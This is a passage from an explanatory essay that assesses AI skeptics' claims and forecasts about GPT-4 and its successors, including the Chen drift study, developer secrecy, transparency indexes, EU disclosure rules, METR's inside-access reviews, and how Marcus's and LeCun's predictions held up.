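| Answering multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1% | 38% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |

The study attracted a lot of attention because many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed that the study showed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil (later renamed AI as Normal Technology). They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers regularly change through cheaper further training. A model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular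 prompt.

In the programming test, Chen and colleagues had asked for code only. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which would have made it display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running. Without the marks, it solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 in March, so GPT-4 had, if anything, become better at programming. Chen and colleagues added this check only in a revised version of the study. Formatting also seems to explain part of the biggest improvement. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer on Wikipedia but did not put it in the form that the surrounding software required.

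Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the original prime-number test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that both versions were guessing and that only the default answer had changed.

For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites. Always guessing "prime" would score 50%, but the March version of GPT-4 scored 84%. The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could recognise these easy cases and may have guessed on many of the hard ones. The June version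 did not follow the instruction to work step by step, wrote an average of four characters instead of 638, and called almost every number composite.

So the study is poor evidence that GPT-4 lost ability, but good evidence that its behaviour changed a lot in three months. Even on the medical questions, where the score barely moved, 12% of the answers were different. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved. The programmer Simon Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, he asks how anyone can build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways every few months.

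OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, which made the comparison possible, but according to AI as Normal Technology it maintained each one for only a few months. This weakened the skeptics' evidence as well as OpenAI's. If a critic published a question that GPT-4 got wrong and the next version got it right, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had improved the underlying ability or trained the model on that example.

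The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

### What secrecy protects

The access outsiders need depends on what they want to find out. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its behaviour, and most of the experiments on GPT-4 needed nothing more. To examine how a model produces its answers, researchers need its weights, or parameters. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. To measure contamination directly, researchers need the training data or a developer willing to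 search it.

The risks of disclosure differ in the same way. Weights are the riskiest thing to release, because nobody can recall them if a model turns out to help with cyberattacks. Forward Future's *The Refusal Nobody Tests For* quotes a 2026 statement of Anthropic's position that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", but that broad access may not help defenders more than attackers. This is a serious argument about weights but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of data sources or the number of test questions found in the data, since neither would help an attacker much.

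Competition better explains why a company would withhold the details of a model's design and training, since those details could save a rival a lot of time and money. It may also explain some of the secrecy about data, because choosing and cleaning data is a large part of the work. Lawsuits give every developer another reason to say little about where its data came from, though OpenAI did not mention them. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

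Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can also overlap. If publishing a method helps other companies build powerful systems sooner, its developer can call it both commercially valuable and dangerous to share. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason matters more to the company. Marcus's comparison with Coca-Cola partly avoids this problem, because even a company with good reasons for secrecy can refrain from presenting its results as science.

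### Three editions of the transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which Kapoor co-wrote, introduced a score for how much AI developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
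| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 (IBM) |

The rise in the second edition came partly from a new procedure. In 2023 the researchers had looked for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public for an average of 16.6 indicators. This was real progress, though some of the information may have been unpublished only because nobody had asked for it.

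The fall in 2025 needs similar caution. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. For six companies, the researchers again had to find the information themselves. But some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

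Wan and colleagues also report that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. The skeptics had needed this information more than any other to interpret GPT-4's scores, and a company could publish it without revealing much about its methods. By the end of 2025, no company had met this demand.

### European law and open models

Gebru and her co-authors had asked for legal requirements, and the European Union introduced some. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market.

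*How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports poor compliance among the largest developers. It describes a review of five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The sample is small, and the companies that published early were probably the most willing to disclose.

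*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the Act's documentation rules. The average was 27 out of 42. Apertus 70B came first with 38, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 31.

A summary of the data would answer some questions about copyright and privacy, but it would rarely tell a researcher whether the data included a particular exam question. Disclosure may also change little by itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites a warning by Guha and colleagues that such rules can be easy to adopt and still give consumers no protection they can act on. So the EU has partly met the demand for a legal duty, but not in a way that would have settled the argument about GPT-4's scores.

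Open-weight models have done more for research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best of them are about four months behind the best closed models on long tasks. Researchers can keep a permanent copy of a very capable model, repeat each other's experiments on it and examine its activations. This largely solves the problem of changing baselines that Rogers raised, as long as researchers can accept a model slightly behind the leaders.

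Releasing a model's weights does not solve the problem of training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some other models, such as Olmo 3 and Apertus, were released with their training data as well as their weights. This makes it possible to study contamination properly in those models, but a result about Olmo 3 is only indirect evidence about a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

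### Outside reviewers with inside access

Some companies have shown selected outsiders evidence that they withhold from the public. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models with this kind of access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both the full draft and the redacted one. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

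In its largest review of this kind, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

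Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other AI developers, which combines the two reasons OpenAI gave in 2023. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

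The arrangement still revealed something the public could not have found out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, putting the best estimate just below two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but suggested that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

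This arrangement is much closer to what OpenAI offered in 2023, which was technical details for selected advisers, than to what Marcus or Gebru and her co-authors wanted. It is far better than no outside review, but the company decides whom to admit and what they may publish, and scientists elsewhere cannot repeat the analysis.

Inside access to one company also leaves some questions about test scores unanswered. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own combined index of test results, but by only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. To check the second explanation, METR would need to know how those other companies trained their models.

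## Which predictions held up

A forecast is easy to score if it gives a date, a class of systems and a threshold for success. Most of the skeptics' forecasts lacked at least one of these. LeCun (2023), for example, wrote in October that autoregressive language models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that bigger models and more training data would not fix this. He named a class of systems but gave no date and didn't say how much planning would count as a fix.

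*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives forecasts that are much easier to check. There are two for each of five areas, one with about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. The 80% forecast about games was that an AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training for it.

Forecasts given as probabilities can receive partial credit. A common method is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36, worse than saying 50%. But he was less than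 a year early about AI, since OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

The skeptics rarely gave probabilities, so scoring them takes more judgment.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus published the most complete set of forecasts on 25 December 2022, almost three months before GPT-4's release. Marcus expected GPT-4 to blow minds and to "totally eclipse ChatGPT", which was about right. He also made seven "dark predictions":

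1. GPT-4 would make a significant number of stupid errors that were hard to foresee.
2. Its reasoning about physical, psychological and mathematical matters would be unreliable, especially in long and complex scenarios. It would not give reliable medical advice.
3. Fluent hallucinations would be common and easy to induce.
4. Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to databases, virtual assistants and other software.
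5. It would not be AGI. Without outside aids, it could not beat Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy. Nor could it drive a car reliably or guide a versatile household robot.
6. Alignment, or getting machines to do what people want, would remain a critical unsolved problem.
7. Scaling alone would help only up to a point. Within a decade, the field would turn to combining language models with other techniques, and trustworthy AGI would come from more structured systems with more built-in knowledge.

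The first six predictions are about GPT-4, but Marcus later applied them to other models, so it is fair to score them against those models too.

| Prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stupid errors | Right | Right | Right, but fewer errors | Right, but far fewer errors |
| 2a. Unreliable reasoning | Right | Mostly right | Partly right | Wrong for much of mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
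| 2b. Unreliable medical advice | Right | Probably right | Unclear | Doubtful for diagnosis, open for patient care |
| 3. Common hallucinations | Right | Right | Right | Probably right, but less so |
| 4. Unreliable with other software | Mostly right | Partly right | Wrong for programming, mostly right elsewhere | Mostly wrong |
| 5. Not AGI by itself | Right | Right | Right | Probably right for cars and robots, disputed for AGI |
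| 6. Alignment unsolved | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 7. Scaling falls short, hybrids follow | Too early | Too early | Partly right | Right about scaling, disputed about hybrids |

Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 held up very well. On its release, he wrote that nobody could rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which combined GPT-4 with web search, was still making things up. But most of these predictions were safe, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT already had all of these faults and "a significant number" of errors could mean almost any number.

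The fourth prediction was riskier, and it has held up worst. It looked good in June 2023, when most of GPT-4's programs wouldn't run as delivered because the model had added formatting marks. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced a feature that forces a model's output into whatever format the programmer specifies, although it cannot make the content correct. By 2025 programmers were using language models that edit files and run software. Progress was slower in other kinds of work. *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. The week-long tasks that the best models now finish about half the time require them to operate other software throughout.

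The fifth prediction is hard to refute because of the words "without external aids". If a language model guided a robot by using a separate planning program, Marcus could say that the program was an external aid. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program, so he was in effect predicting that a language model alone would lose to a hybrid.

### How Marcus scored himself

In March 2024 Marcus posted another seven forecasts for the rest of that year. In his own review in January 2025, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released.

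| Forecast for 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models at about GPT-4's level | Right | Out of date | Out of date |
| No advance worthy of the name GPT-5 | Right, apart from o3 | Disputed, since GPT-5 was out | Wrong |
| No robust solution to hallucination | Right | Right | Probably right |
| A price war | Right, by his account | Expired | Expired |
| Little technical advantage for any company | Right, by his account | Right, by his account | Partly right, as open-weight models are months behind |
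| Limited corporate adoption | Right, by his account | Expired | Expired |
| Modest profits | Right, by his account | Right, by his account | Expired |

Only the 2024 column counts as a formal score. The later columns show how quickly the technical forecasts went out of date. The other four forecasts are about business and are weak evidence about what the models could do, because a company can lose money on an excellent product if its rivals sell something equally good for less.

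Marcus also admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors", as he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding. He acknowledged that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared and that he had overstated how disillusioned people would become in 2024.

Marcus then made 25 forecasts for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. That is an excellent record if "high confidence" meant about 95%. The 17 included "no AGI in 2025", which some prominent people disputed at the time, but also safe bets such as continued copyright lawsuits and hallucinations. The post gives no score for the eight less confident forecasts. One was that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, but they rose.

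Marcus predicted 2025 more accurately than the boldest optimists, even allowing for his easy questions. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have a system that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. That prediction was also false.

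In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus republished his 2022 predictions, with the model's name changed, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He admits there that he copied virtually every word and only "trimmed a few lines". Those lines include the prediction about medical advice.

Marcus argued that the same list still applied after almost three years, and for GPT-5 it largely did. But the list could not show much progress. GPT-5 solved ten times as many plainly worded planning problems as GPT-4.1, yet both models count as "unreliable" on the list.

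### Medical advice

Doctors provide a natural threshold for judging the medical prediction. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, updates its hypotheses and then orders more tests if necessary. A component called an orchestrator organises this work by simulating a panel of medical experts.

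According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases when they used textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they didn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

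The comparison somewhat favors the system because the physicians worked alone, whereas a general doctor with a baffling patient would normally call in specialists. The cases were also simulations, so the study did not test treatment or whether patients would recover. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Other research from 2026 supports a cautious reading. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* describes a study in which GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored highest, at 78%, on a measure of clinical competence. Succi, one of the researchers, concluded that such models still need very close human oversight. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, responds to a separate study in *Science*. He objects to a press release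 about AI outperforming doctors in emergency room decisions, because the task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to manage patients.

Whether Marcus's prediction still holds depends on what "reliable" means. A system that is wrong in 17% of difficult cases will, as he put it, "occasionally spout plausible-sounding but dangerous nonsense", but the physicians were wrong far more often. If "reliable" means at least as accurate as a general doctor with a textbook, MAI-DxO was reliable at diagnosis in these cases, though nobody has yet shown that it can look after a patient.

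### Fifteen problems that GPT-4 got right

Marcus had also published specific questions that language models got wrong, and these fared very differently from his general predictions. In his June 2022 blog post *My Bet*, Scott Alexander retested 15 of them on a newer version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had got nine of them wrong. For instance, it completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". The newer GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked it. The original GPT-3 had got the other six wrong. For example, it wrote that a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice would kill the drinker. The newer version got four of the six right and earned half a mark for another.

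Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks a year or two later, and Marcus then finds slightly harder ones. Alexander claimed that none of the examples had identified something language models could never do, but he did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence.

Marcus replied the next day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that his argument had never depended on the particular examples. He and Ernest Davis had described six classes of failure, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought all six persisted. Davis got the newer GPT-3 to fail again on his first try. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and it answered that this would take nine months.

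Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only questions that an older model had failed, so he could not detect questions on which the newer model had got worse. Chance can also make a model appear to improve under this method. If a model gets each question right half the time at random, a tester who repeats six questions it failed will see at least four right answers about a third of the time, even though the model has not changed.

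This objection is much weaker against GPT-4. Soon after its release, a reader of Alexander's blog gave it all 15 questions, and it got every one right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts. Some of the questions had been online since 2020 and may have been in the training data, but the articles containing them quoted wrong answers, and GPT-4 also correctly answered a couple of reworded versions.

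The result does not show that size alone fixed the mistakes, which was Alexander's larger claim. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human ratings and kept its size secret, so nobody outside the company could separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratings.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about what those failures would show. Alexander compared GPT-2's roughly one billion parameters and GPT-3's hundred billion with 100 trillion for the human brain, a figure he called irresponsible. He argued that if a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasons badly and one 1,000 times smaller reasons better, their mistakes are poor evidence that a still larger one would fail.

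That is a good argument against treating GPT-3's failures as proof of a dead end, but it is not evidence that scaling would succeed. Alexander was close to 50% confident in his theory of how the brain develops reasoning.

Marcus's reply would have been stronger if he had turned his six classes of problem into tests with fixed pass marks. If a class stays hard, someone should be able to write a benchmark for it that successive models keep failing. Kambhampati's disguised planning problems and Chollet's ARC puzzles were attempts at this, and each stayed hard for models for a few years.

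### The wager with Miles Brundage

Marcus did agree to a test with a date and a threshold in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
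- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
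- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide. The systems may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges are to consider what is feasible with around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

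The loser of the bet gives money to a charity the winner chooses, with Brundage risking $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. Taken at face value, those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning. But in early January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

The bet is still open. At the end of 2025, Marcus thought the best system had done at most four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Brundage's position has improved a great deal since then. Claude and Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean suggest that converting proofs is within reach, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's small games are encouraging for the video game task, but "almost any new video game" covers much more.

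Other tasks are less clear-cut. The bet requires a system to write bug-free code reliably, so finishing week-long tasks half the time is not enough. The judges will also have to decide whether a famous proof counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, and how much human guidance counts as "little". Brundage can lose only two tasks, so if the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all the others.

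### Four kinds of forecast

The skeptics' forecasts did well or badly largely according to what kind of claim they made.

| Kind of forecast | Example | How such forecasts fared |
|---|---|---|
| A given failure will persist | LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" won't learn that an object moves with its table | Badly, usually within a few years |
| Some failures will persist | Marcus: GPT-4 will still make stupid errors | Very well |
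| Scaling alone will not suffice | LeCun: size and data won't fix planning | Fairly well, if scaling means pretraining |
| A task is out of reach | Bender and Koller: arithmetic is beyond any pure language model | Well for a named model or a near date, badly as a permanent limit |

Forecasts that a model will fail a specific problem are the easiest to refute, because one right answer is enough. Developers also have a strong incentive to fix well-known mistakes, and later models may train on discussions of them. A refuted forecast of this kind is therefore weak evidence against the theory behind it, unless the model also solves new problems of the same type.

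Forecasts that some failures will persist have the opposite weakness, because they would be correct for GPT-4 and for a model a thousand times more reliable. If people ask a model a million questions and it makes an absurd mistake once in 10,000, they will still have 100 to post online. Such a forecast was still a useful warning in 2023 to a lawyer who might have trusted GPT-4 to find real cases.

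LeCun's claim that more data would not fix poor planning is a better test of scaling. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model not trained to reason at length, was still poor at planning, while GPT-5 did far better. That supports his claim if "more data" means more pretraining text. But he presented the claim as a reason to doubt that autoregressive models were approaching human-level AI, and GPT-5 is still autoregressive. Reinforcement learning also produces a kind of training data, since the model learns from its own attempts, so his claim about data holds only if those attempts don't count.

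Claims that a task was out of reach held up when they were modest. Bubeck was right that GPT-4 could not prove new theorems, and Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Arkoudas went further and called it implausible that any system built on a language model would reason as well as an average engineer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make his view very hard to defend.

### Are reasoning models hybrids?

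Marcus's seventh prediction matters most for judging his overall view, and people disagree about whether it is coming true. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as explicit rules, logic and ordinary computer programs. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this approach, because they did much better when they could write and run code.

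This defence goes back to his 2022 reply to Alexander, where he made an exception for language models "hybridized with symbolic systems" and gave the example of Jurassic-X, a system from the company AI21. His prediction for GPT-4 also mentioned "explicit tools for reasoning and planning".

The opposing view is that a reasoning model is a language model with further training. It still writes one token at a time, and nobody has programmed rules of logic or facts about the world into it. On this view, running a Python program doesn't make the model a hybrid, because the program is a tool, like an accountant's calculator.

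Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched a specialised planning program without using any tools, so its planning ability did not come from symbolic software. Marcus's case for symbolic software is stronger in mathematics, where Lean caught errors that might otherwise have ruined a long proof, though the language model still had to come up with steps worth checking.

Case and Danger offer more direct evidence for hybrids in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program uses no neural network and solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. They then combined it with the best neural entry from the 2025 competition and scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard, though the winning entry of December 2026 did far better. They conclude that the two approaches work better together. That is probably true of these two programs,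 but combining any two systems that make different mistakes tends to help.

Microsoft's diagnostic system shows how unclear the category is. Its orchestrator adds structure around a language model, which loosely fits Marcus's prediction, but that structure is a simulated panel of doctors played by language models.

Much of the disagreement arises because Marcus made two claims in the same article. He predicted that the field would move towards "integrating them with a wide range of other techniques", which it did much sooner than the decade he allowed. He also claimed that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Today's models do not confirm this second claim, because tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers are at the edge of the system rather than its core. They do not refute it either, because nobody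 has shown that current systems are trustworthy.

In 2022, Alexander made forecasts about the same dispute. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would do so without a shift to the kind of neurosymbolic system Marcus wanted, and a 40% chance that it would need no other major change. No one can score these forecasts until people agree that AGI exists.

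Secrecy makes the question harder to settle. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not explain how its unreleased model produced hundreds of mathematical results. The model might have written each proof in one attempt and then sent it to Lean, or gone back and forth with Lean many times. He thinks the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever". Outsiders can judge the proofs but cannot tell from them how much of the work Lean did.

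### People who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the best-known skeptic to have changed his mind. In 1979 he predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong. In 2022 he was still scathing about GPT-3, which had given a date when he and a colleague asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was last moved across Egypt.

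A year later, after GPT-4's release, he said in an interview that recent progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he was afraid AI would soon eclipse people. But that same summer he criticised an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice as nothing like his own writing. His change of mind was mainly about where the technology was heading, and it is better evidence of how surprising the progress was than of how GPT-4 worked.

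Other skeptics revised narrower claims. Mitchell accepted that Othello-GPT had a model of the board, and Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 did some approximate reasoning. Some people became more skeptical. By the end of 2025, Marcus could cite doubts about the prevailing approach from Sutskever, whose work had done much to popularise scaling, and from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

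Marcus has kept his main position. In 2022 he wrote that language models on their own were "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world", and that he could retire if that ever changed, but he did not say how much improvement would count.
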